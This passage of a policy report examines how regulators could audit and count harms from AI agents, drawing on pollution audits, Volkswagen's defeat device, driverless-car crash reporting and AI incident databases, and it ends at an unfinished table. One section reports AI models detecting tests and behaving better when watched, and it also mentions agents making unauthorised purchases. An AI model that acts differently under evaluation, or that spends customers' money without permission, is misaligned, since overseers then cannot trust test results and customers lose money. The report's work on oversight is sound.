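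There is no similar evidence for the separate effects of randomly assigning auditors or using the central pool. Those two changes most directly address who chooses and pays the auditor, so the experiment can't show that removing the company's choice would be enough. A regulator copying the reform should copy all of it, particularly the repeat measurements, because auditors can't be paid for accuracy without them.

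Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant, including new pollution equipment, and produced benefits of $7,300 per plant. But the experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors. The reform also didn't get more plants to take part. In each group, roughly 30% of plants submitted no audit in a given year.

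### The emissions test that Volkswagen's cars recognised

Gujarat's auditors booked their visits in advance under both systems, so a plant could run its filters properly for the day. Even an honest auditor would then have recorded less pollution than the plant usually emitted. Volkswagen similarly programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run their pollution controls fully only during those tests.

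Software in certain Volkswagen diesel models detected the official US emissions test by monitoring steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. It turned the emissions controls fully on during the test and reduced them in normal driving, when the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

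Researchers at West Virginia University revealed the problem, which official checks on cars already in use had missed. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group, had hired them to study diesel emissions. The researchers drove a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board. Some of the readings were far above the US standard.

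These findings led the agency and California's air regulator to investigate, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Volkswagen first blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but new tests showed little improvement. The regulators then refused to approve the next year's diesel models until the company could explain the results. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that its cars contained software designed to defeat the test.

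Paying the laboratory differently wouldn't have helped, because its measurements were accurate. If the subject of a test can tell that it is being tested, the results show only how it behaves during tests. So even independent auditors need a way to observe its ordinary behaviour.

### Tests that AI models can recognise

AI developers and outside testers have found that models can sometimes detect when they are being tested. Some models have written in their reasoning that a task looked artificial, and some have behaved better when they detected a test. Unlike in the Volkswagen case, nobody has to program this behaviour, and the developer may not know about it. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will behave with customers.

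A company can mislead auditors, for instance by giving them a more cautious version of the model than the one customers use. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to confirm that the system they test is the one in use. They also want to bar companies from watching the tests or training models on the questions without the auditor's consent.

If an auditor tests the shopping agent from the headphones example in a made-up online shop, the agent might ask for confirmation every time there and still charge real customers without asking. Examining a random sample of real customers' tasks after they finish would be the closest equivalent to driving the car on the road. Testers could also open ordinary accounts without telling the deployer. Brundage and colleagues point out that testing a company's controls against abuse is of little use if the company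 gives the testers special treatment. But many companies' terms of use prohibit such testing, so the testers would need legal protection.

Few tasks cause harm, so an auditor needs a large sample to estimate the number of harms precisely. The deployer in the missing-records example has four unauthorised purchases a day among 10,000 tasks, which would add up to 1,460 a year. To estimate that annual number to within 5% with 95% confidence, an auditor choosing tasks at random would have to examine about half of the year's 3.65 million tasks. The auditor could reduce the work by examining only tasks that ended in a payment.

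Gross under-reporting is much easier to catch. If the true rate were twelve purchases per 10,000 tasks and the deployer reported four, a random sample of 10,000 tasks would contain about twelve. If the reported rate were true, a sample would contain twelve or more only about once in a thousand times. Sampling could expose a deployer that hid two-thirds of its harm, but an auditor would struggle to apply anything like the EU's 5% materiality threshold.

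### Who audits AI companies in 2026

Brundage and colleagues reviewed outside assessment of AI developers as it stood in December 2025. They found a small field, with probably a few hundred full-time staff. It included non-profits such as Apollo Research and METR, which later investigated the agent incidents of July 2026, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Philanthropists and AI companies provided most of the non-profits' funding.

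Companies took part voluntarily and usually negotiated confidential contracts with evaluators, which could restrict what the evaluators published. Most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary customer, though a few saw more, such as a model's written reasoning or internal documents. Evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks to do their work and often had only days. Even an evaluator that took no money from a company depended on its goodwill for access to the next model, which creates much the same pressure as a fee.

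Even so, British and American government testers have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. METR also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first real audits in the field.

They propose four levels of assurance, with rough estimates of the cost:

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor relies on | Estimated cost |
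|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system and the company's own statements | $300,000–$600,000 |
| Moderate | Several months | Internal records, staff interviews and repeats of some company tests | $1 million or more |
| High | Several years | Full access to models, and continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on hardware and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year |

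They recommend limited assurance as a minimum for developers of the most capable models and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the leading developers. A moderate-assurance audit could catch carelessness and selective reporting of test results, but would probably miss sophisticated fraud. They think nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels.

For a harm budget, the proposal's scope is a bigger limitation. It covers developers but not companies that deploy someone else's model without significantly extending its abilities. The shopping service would probably be left out unless its payment tools counted as such an extension. Brundage and colleagues also compared their risk categories with 300 recent AI incidents and acknowledged that the categories didn't cover incidents without very significant harm. A harm budget would have to include many such small losses.

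One new service comes closer to auditing deployers. The US accountants' professional body and AIUC, a company that insures AI agents, have combined a standard review of a company's data controls with technical tests of its agents, repeated every quarter. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a promising step. But neither the review nor the tests would show how much money the agents had cost customers.

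### The White House accord and the proposed laws

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord that commits them to outside assessment. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. They also promised to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place by the end of January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

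Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that left out the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the missing definitions still matter. However, Gujarat required qualifications, certificates and rotation, and its auditors misreported anyway, so better definitions would also need repeat measurements and real penalties.

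California's approach relies more on government. Its 2025 law on the most advanced AI models lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that public bodies can verify. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says the state needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate. OpenAI has endorsed a plan to require outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

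Shallow compulsory audits could make things worse. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. A deployer might use a clean but narrow audit to defend itself against customers whose losses the auditor never looked for.

### Objections to deeper audits

Companies have good reason to worry about giving outsiders access, because a leak could expose trade secrets, customer data or a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to copy the model. Brundage and colleagues reply that other industries already share sensitive information with auditors and potential buyers. Auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and could face penalties for leaks. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried software that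 lets an evaluator test a model without either side revealing its secrets to the other, though so far only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

The worry about weights is less serious for a harm budget, because an auditor can count unauthorised purchases from orders, instructions and payment records without seeing inside the model. But those records contain customers' private information, so the auditor would need strict limits on what it could keep.

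Cost is a harder problem for small deployers. The cheapest audit in the table would cost the headphones deployer at least three times its annual harm cap of $100,000. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to cut some costs, and they suggest an industry levy to help pay for audits. A regulator could also order a much narrower check, such as an independent recount of a few thousand tasks. That might catch serious under-reporting, but it would provide little evidence about whether the deployer's safety controls were sound.

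Auditors are also scarce, and many of the experts hold shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning such shares directly, and they want audit firms to avoid depending heavily on one client. In other industries, a common warning level is 10% or 15% of a firm's fees from a single client. A firm that audited only the six companies in the accord, for equal fees, would get about 17% from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may therefore need a higher threshold, or that audit firms may need to find other kinds of work.

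They propose training academics and letting recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical tasks under an independent lead. Gujarat's engineering colleges are an encouraging precedent, but measuring wastewater is an established skill, while methods for evaluating AI are still unreliable. Random assignment would also achieve less if only two or three firms could do the work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they need time to learn how a client operates.

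Brundage and colleagues list alternatives to payment by the audited company, including payment by insurers, by a pool run by a regulator or by the businesses that use AI models. They don't choose one because they think the evidence is too limited. They wanted progress towards such alternatives by the end of 2026, which is also the deadline for the six companies in the accord to hire auditors themselves.

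## Crash reporting for driverless cars

Governments count the harms of driverless cars more fully than those of any other autonomous system. Since 2021, companies in the US have had to report individual crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, which publishes most of the information they file. One company, Waymo, also publishes how far its cars drive without a human driver, so researchers can calculate their crash rate and compare it with that of human drivers.

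### Who has to report, and how fast

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current rules and runs until April 2028. It binds named companies that make automated vehicles, supply their equipment or software, or operate them. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. Many private cars have Level 2 systems.

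| Result of the crash | Systems covered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Both | Five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Automated driving only | Five days |
| Property damage probably above $1,000 | Automated driving only | 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Automated driving only | 15th of the next month |

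The reporting rule covers a crash on a public road if the driving system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash began. A company therefore can't avoid reporting the crash by having the car hand control to a human just before impact. A similar rule for shopping agents would cover a bad purchase that the agent set up and the customer completed with the final click.

The deadline runs from the day the company receives notice of the crash. Even an unverified news story or customer complaint counts as notice. The company must also report crashes in which its car touched nothing but allegedly played a part, for example if someone alleges that the car's braking caused two other vehicles to collide.

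The company reports the vehicle's identification number, the system in use, the most severe injury, the damage, the car's movement before the crash and whether airbags deployed. It also writes an account of what happened. If important facts change after a five-day report, it must file an update the following month. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

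### What the 2025 amendment changed

Before June 2025, companies had one day to report a serious crash, and they had to report any driverless car crash that damaged property, however minor the damage. NHTSA lengthened the deadline to five days, added the $1,000 threshold and stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes whose only serious result was a tow. It also dropped the zip code from the form, then restored it in September 2025. Consumer Reports, a product-testing and advocacy group, objected that the new version exempted some crashes and did little about underreporting by companies.

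The old rule produced many trivial reports, such as one of a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. But a plain $1,000 threshold would exclude the $300 headphones from a harm budget, along with most of the small losses that a budget is meant to add up. NHTSA's exception for cars that hit something is a better model. A similar rule could require deployers to report every loss that their agents directly caused, however small, but only the larger losses in which the agents played a lesser part.

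Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. Researchers lose the most when the narrative is withheld. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, read hundreds of narratives. Nearly all had some text blacked out, and a few were blank.

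### From filings to a rate

The number of filings is a poor guide to the number of crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) began with 3,773 filings on automated driving systems, covering crashes up to August 2026. Many were updates, or second reports of the same crash by another company. Jang removed these, along with events outside the study's scope, such as those in parking lots or with the system switched off, which left 2,450 incidents. NHTSA also acknowledges that companies sometimes misclassified driver assistance as automated driving, and vice versa.

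A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven, and two rates are comparable only if they count the same thing. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so an average fleet would have a rate of 3.3. As Waymo points out in explaining its own method, comparing that with 1.9 would make the fleet look nearly 80% worse than average.

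No federal rule makes companies report their mileage, so Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. They found 41 crashes by driverless cars from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, that seemed serious enough to report to the police, but without Cruise's mileage they couldn't tell whether that was a lot for the distance driven.

### Waymo against human drivers

The latest peer-reviewed comparison is by Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. It compares Waymo's federal crash reports with police records and mileage for human drivers in the same areas, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Among the eleven crash types studied, Waymo improved most on human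 drivers in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where its rate of crashes with injuries was 96% lower. No crash type was significantly more common for Waymo.

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It publishes these results, using the same methods:

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
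| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The first row corresponds to about 180 crashes with injuries, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were front-to-rear collisions, the type with the smallest significant reduction, 48%. In most such crashes, the other driver runs into the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles rear-ended them only about 40% less often, a difference that could be due to chance. Waymo counts all of these crashes, whoever was at fault. Anyone setting a harm budget would have to decide what share of them should count against the company.

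### Crashes that the police never hear about

Human drivers often don't report crashes, while Waymo's cars record theirs with sensors and the company has to report them. Comparing reported crashes without correcting for this difference would make human drivers look safer than they are.

NHTSA estimates that drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to police. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the recorded rate by 0.68. Kusano and colleagues did so for injury crashes, and Waymo still does. Without the correction, Waymo's benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and its reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 74%, so most of the reduction doesn't depend on the correction. The airbag comparison uses no correction and also shows an 82% reduction.

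Teoh and colleagues read the companies' narratives of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They judged that 22% would have been reported, even counting the doubtful cases. Waymo had 64 of these crashes in 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. This rate was 68% lower than the 4.06 per million miles for human drivers (95% confidence interval, 60% to 75%).

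Under both approaches, Waymo crashes less than human drivers, but the human baselines can differ widely. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Teoh and colleagues did not correct for unreported crashes, and their figure covers the wider urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's figure represents the busier streets where its cars mostly drive. Both choices are defensible, which is a good reason for a regulator, not the company, to set the baseline for a harm budget.

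Reading the narratives also has a weakness, because the companies write them. Jang had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classify the crashes from the text. In 26 of them, the form's entries on where the vehicles made contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified only 7 of these from the narratives. At least 18% of the narratives for crashes in which an airbag deployed didn't mention the airbag. A regulator that used AI to sort deployers' incident reports could easily adopt the deployers' view of who was to blame.

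Some apparently objective measures of severity also mislead. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow, against 159 in which the other vehicle did. Automated cars mostly get hit while standing still, so damage alone can't explain the difference. Companies tow a car whenever it can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is minor. A deployer might likewise shut down an agent after a minor error, so a regulator that treated every shutdown as a serious incident would penalise caution.

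Empty cars also lower the injury figures. About half of the driverless cars in Jang's comparison had nobody inside, which accounts for roughly 42% of the gap in severity between their crashes and human drivers' crashes. Fewer injuries are a benefit, but this part of the gap isn't evidence that driverless cars drive better.

### Why deaths take so many more miles

Teoh and colleagues counted 14 nonfatal injury crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, or 0.28 per million. Chance affects such counts, so a fleet with the same underlying risk might have had 10 or 20. The exact Poisson interval, the usual formula for random counts, gives a 95% range of 7.7 to 23.5 crashes, or 0.15 to 0.47 per million miles. The human rate was 1.49, more than three times the top of that range, so 50 million miles are enough to distinguish the two rates for nonfatal injury crashes.

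Waymo's 50 million miles are too few to show whether its cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Human drivers had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or one every 45 million miles, and Waymo had none. But a fleet with the same rate as human drivers would average 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, and would have about a 33% chance (e^(−1.1)) of having none.

To show with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate is below the human rate, a fleet with no fatal crashes has to drive 136 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have three fatal crashes over that distance, so a fleet with the same rate would have only about a 5% chance (e^(−3)) of having none. The same test for injuries takes 2 million miles. A single fatal crash, whoever caused it, raises the requirement to 215 million miles, and a second raises it to 286 million, more than Waymo had driven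 by June 2026. Waymo says it doesn't report deaths separately from serious injuries because it hasn't driven enough miles.

This is a problem for an annual harm budget. Suppose the headphone deployer's agents, which run 3.65 million tasks a year, leak a customer's medical records once in every 10 million tasks on average, and the regulator counts each leak as $1 million of harm. In about seven years out of ten, there is no leak and the deployer can stay under its $100,000 cap. In the other three, the same agents cause at least ten times the harm the cap allows. The regulator could average harm over several years, but then a deployer whose agents had become more dangerous could do damage for longer before being penalized.

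### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, and she fell underneath. It stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

The next day, Cruise gave NHTSA a video that included the period after the crash, and then filed the one-day report that the rules required at the time. The report's written account didn't mention the dragging, according to NHTSA. Cruise also left it out of its ten-day report and added it only the following month (*NHTSA, automated driving systems manufacturer Cruise agree to consent order*, Products Liability Law Reporter, 2024). Cruise maintained that it had reviewed the incident reasonably and in good faith.

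California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown it footage ending at the car's first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. The department then asked for the full video. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole recording at the first meeting. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had planned to play the video without describing the dragging, and that a bad internet connection had interrupted the video.

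Four authorities acted against the company:

| Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles, October 2023 | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission, June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million, plus a plan to improve its crash reporting |
| US Justice Department, November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine, after Cruise admitted submitting a false report |

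NHTSA also made Cruise submit regular reports on its operations and meet officials every quarter, according to Insurance Journal's *Cruise Gets More Oversight After California Robotaxi Dragging Incident* (2024).

The fines total about $2.1 million, or about 0.02% of the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the robotaxi business. Cruise had also halted driverless service nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars, Newsday reported. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff.

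The concealment didn't cause all of those losses. The crash itself would have been damaging, and General Motors blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding when it withdrew. But losing permission to operate almost certainly hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. Most companies that deploy office or web agents don't need a permit, so a regulator couldn't threaten to revoke one and would have to rely on much larger fines.

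### What office and web agents lack

Cars are easiest to compare with agents on attribution. A car has a number plate and a registered owner, and a robotaxi often has the company's name on the door. Web agents have no equivalent that their victims can routinely see. But identifying the car doesn't settle who was to blame, and NHTSA doesn't ask companies to divide responsibility for a crash.

Agents also have no natural measure of exposure. A mile is the same length for every company, but a task could be one search or a week of bookkeeping, so a deployer could halve its harm per task by splitting every task in two. For shopping agents, the regulator could use the number of payments or the amount spent, which would be harder to manipulate, but neither measure would work for an agent that edits software or answers email.

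Harm from office and web agents is sometimes harder to detect than a car crash. Crashes leave dents and injuries, and other drivers, police or insurers often see them. Some damage by agents is just as obvious, such as a deleted database or money missing from an account, but a wrong figure in a spreadsheet can go unnoticed for months.

NHTSA's order defines fairly clearly which crashes count, by specifying public roads and the 30-second window, but it doesn't supply a common unit of harm. Companies record only the worst injury in each crash, so a crash that seriously injures four people gets the same injury rating as one that seriously injures one person. NHTSA has separately estimated what crashes cost society, and a regulator could use those estimates as a starting point for severity weights. No comparable estimates exist for most of the harm that office agents cause.

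Companies that run driverless cars must already report crashes, but no independent body routinely approves their reports in the way the EU's verifiers approve those of power plants. NHTSA relies on checking the reports against other evidence. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. In the Cruise case, the regulator could compare the written report with a video it already had. For an office agent, the closest equivalent to that video is the agent log, and the deployer usually holds the only copy.

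## What AI incident databases count and what they miss

People who can't see a company's agent logs have to rely on publicly known cases of harm. Several organisations collect these cases. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a US non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Both collections depend mainly on news stories, because laws in the EU and California require some companies to report incidents to the authorities but don't require the authorities to publish the reports.

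### How a news story becomes a record

The AI Incident Database covers harms and near harms from AI systems in use, and anyone can submit a report. Editors decide whether each submission concerns a new incident or one already in the database. A new incident gets its own ID number, and later stories about it go under the same number. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) traces this numbering to databases of software flaws and US aviation accidents.

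Editors also look for incidents themselves, sometimes long after the event. Between May and July 2026, they added a wrongful arrest that happened in Maryland in June 2021. A regulator keeping annual accounts of harm would have had to close its 2021 account years before this case was added.

MIT adds risk and severity labels to reports from the AI Incident Database (AIID). Its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that language models sort the reports under five classification schemes, and people don't routinely check the results. MIT therefore ran a pilot comparing eight models with expert reviewers.

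The OECD's process is almost entirely automatic. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives these steps:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes the roughly 1,000 events a day that concern AI.
2. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could.
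3. The models classify each article separately, and the event takes the label that most of its articles received.
4. Another model reads three articles from prominent outlets and writes the title, the summary and the labels, which include the type of harm, its severity and the country.
5. Software finds the ten existing records with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether any of them covers the same event.

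The monitor collects articles on an event for only four days, and the OECD says later articles are likely to appear as separate events. One entry dated 10 November 2026 concerns an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian health department website in June. The news on 10 November was the government's plan for an AI regulator.

A database can contain many more records than distinct incidents. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the OECD monitor for US cases from 2025 in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching records. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

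### How many records there are, and how many involve agents

In mid-November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards. Many of these entries do not describe harm that has happened. Those for 10 November include a forecast that AI could cost Germany 800,000 jobs over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. The total can also fall. In mid-September it dropped from about 17,629 to about 17,048 in around two days, possibly because the OECD had merged or deleted some records.

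The AIID is much smaller, with 1,505 incidents on 17 June 2026, but its growth is accelerating. It added 101 incident IDs from August to October 2025, 108 and 109 in the next two quarters, and 148 from May to July 2026. By mid-November the newest record was Incident 1828, about 210 IDs higher than three and a half months earlier. According to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), Stanford University's AI Index used the database to count 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. These figures are provisional because, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes, editors keep adding incidents to past years.

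Most of these incidents don't involve agents. MIT reports that about half of the AIID's incidents are labelled "intentionally caused", and many are scams or deepfakes made by people. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of the agents' share. Of the 3,754 records in the AIID and AIAAIC, another public collection, it identifies 695, or about 19%, in which an agent's dealings with people had gone wrong.

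Wang and colleagues define an agent broadly enough to include chatbots and voice assistants. In 453 of their 695 cases, a person was involved at every step. The agent took the lead in the other 242, about 6% of all the records, and these are closer to what a harm budget would cover. Wang and colleagues also checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had not selected, and found 23 more that qualified. That rate implies about 230 missed cases, so the total under their broad definition is probably above 900.

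One case in these databases closely resembles the headphones purchase. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. The purchase was probably recorded only because the customer was a journalist. Most people who lost $31 this way would complain to the company or do nothing.

A specialist collection captures more detail about agents but has its own selection bias. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events. In 336 of them, an agent built on generative AI acted, and only 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm. Many of the others are demonstrations by security researchers. Kumar and colleagues warn that the 24% reflects which events they collected and doesn't measure how risky agents are.

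### Standard fields and shared reporting

Records from different databases are hard to combine because each database describes incidents differently. The OECD has tried to fix this with a common reporting framework of 29 criteria, such as the country, the industry, the people affected and the harm. Governments can adopt it while keeping their own laws. The OECD's incident monitor already fills in some of these fields from news stories, and the OECD has been developing a form for submitting incidents directly.

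CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, proposes in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* that companies be required to report certain incidents, while other organisations and individuals could report voluntarily and the public would have an easy way to do so. Under what CSET calls a federated framework, one authority would set a minimum list of fields, which agencies in health, transport and other sectors could adapt. An independent agency would investigate the most significant incidents.

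CSET uses health care as its cautionary example, because voluntary reporting there missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. In US cybersecurity, by contrast, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, and some of these requirements duplicate each other, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025).

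Incident databases would need extra fields to cover agents. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, consulted 23 experts on security incidents and suggest recording the agent's tools, level of autonomy and use of memory, but journalists rarely have such details. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) finds that databases built on public reports hold mostly high-level information, which is enough to spot trends but seldom to find a cause. A news story about the headphones might mention that the agent ignored an instruction, but not whether the deployer had removed a confirmation step the week before, which a regulator would need to know to divide the blame.

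### Why more records needn't mean more harm

Better fields would leave the counting problem untouched. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the number of records mixes together how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how likely anyone is to report it. For shopping agents:

Records = tasks × harms per task × share of harms recorded

Suppose that agents run 10 million tasks in a year and make four unauthorised purchases per 10,000 tasks. If one in 500 of those 4,000 purchases reaches a database, there are eight records. If there are 16 the following year, the agents may have run twice as many tasks, made unauthorised purchases twice as often or attracted twice as much press coverage, and the records alone are not enough to tell which.

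Press coverage changes for reasons that have little to do with harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, says that public interest in AI leads to more reports in the AIID, while individual failures get less coverage as they become routine. It suggests that the second effect is much stronger. If so, the database's growth understates the growth in harm, though nobody has measured by how much.

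Incident counts also depend on where editors look. In *AI Incident Roundup*, which covers the 148 incident IDs added from May to July, AIID editor Daniel Atherton (2026) describes working backwards through local coverage of Kosovo after noticing reports of faked election videos there. At least 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton says such clusters don't measure how often harm occurs in a place. Other countries may have just as many incidents that nobody has looked for.

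Incident databases over-represent large AI companies from the English-speaking world, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) acknowledges, so a little-known deployer could cause as much harm as a famous one and appear far less often. They also tend to miss harms that develop slowly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents involving children, notes that emotional dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that anyone would report.

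Databases also change their definitions. In November 2024 the OECD replaced its older software with language models, and then started relabelling earlier records. Until it finishes, an apparent rise or fall across that date could come from the new method.

Mengesha and colleagues show how an estimate of exposure can change the conclusion. For their question about chatbots and self-harm, they combined ChatGPT's user numbers, the main chatbots' shares of web traffic and OpenAI's published percentages on such conversations. They estimated that US users had about 4 million conversations seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. By their estimates, chatbots responded badly in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad responses therefore rose by two-thirds, while the share of conversations that went badly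 fell from about 60% to 33%.

These figures depend heavily on assuming that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for such errors, their model gave a 59% probability that use was growing while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% probability that both were rising. The remaining 31% covered outcomes too close to call. Under a harm budget, though, the rise in the total would count against the companies even if their chatbots had become safer.

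### What two lists can reveal about the harms they miss

The overlap between two lists can help researchers estimate how many incidents are missing from both. Biologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking one catch, releasing it and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next.

Suppose one database has 300 incidents, another has 200, and 40 are in both. The second database has caught 40 of the first one's 300 incidents, or 13.3%. If it has also caught 13.3% of all incidents, its 200 imply a total of:

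*N* ≈ (300 × 200) ÷ 40 = 1,500

The two databases contain 460 different incidents between them, so if the estimated total of 1,500 is right, about 1,040 are in neither. Even if every assumption holds, the total has a 95% range of roughly 1,100 to 1,900 because of chance.

The method depends on the assumption that being in one list makes an incident no more likely to be in the other. News-based databases badly violate this assumption. Suppose that 100,000 harms occurred, newspapers covered 1,500 of them, and both databases picked their incidents at random from that coverage. The expected overlap would still be 40 and the estimate would still be 1,500. Both numbers would be the same if only 2,000 harms had occurred, because the method would be estimating only the number of harms that newspapers covered.

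In practice, both databases are also more likely to pick up famous cases. Suppose 300 of the 1,500 covered incidents were big stories, and the first database has 200 of these and 100 of the obscure ones, while the second has 140 and 60. The expected overlap rises to about 98, and the estimate drops to about 610, which is too low even as a count of what the newspapers covered. Failing to recognise matches raises the estimate. If 10 of the original 40 matches were missed because the incidents had different titles in the two databases, the estimate would rise to 2,000.

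Wang and colleagues found 20 AIAAIC incidents and 16 AIID incidents with "agent" in the title, and six were in both. The formula gives a total of about 53. At best, this estimates how many publicised incidents an editor would have described with that word. It is too low to be the total number of agent incidents, since their wider search of the same two collections found 695.

A regulator could get a far better estimate by replacing one of the lists with a random sample of the deployer's tasks. A purchase's chance of being sampled wouldn't depend on whether the customer had complained. If the sample contained 60 unauthorised purchases and customers had complained about 15 of them, complaints would cover about a quarter of the total, so 500 complaints in a year would imply about 2,000 unauthorised purchases. But the regulator would need access to the deployer's records to draw the sample.

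Some industries already have several fairly separate sources of incident reports. For example, Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports come through one main system, and at least ten others add to it.

### Designing a reporting system for a harm budget

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries, including nuclear power, pesticides and health care, and identified seven choices that any designer has to make. The last column of this table applies them to a harm budget.

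| Choice | Options | What a harm budget would need |
|---|---|---|
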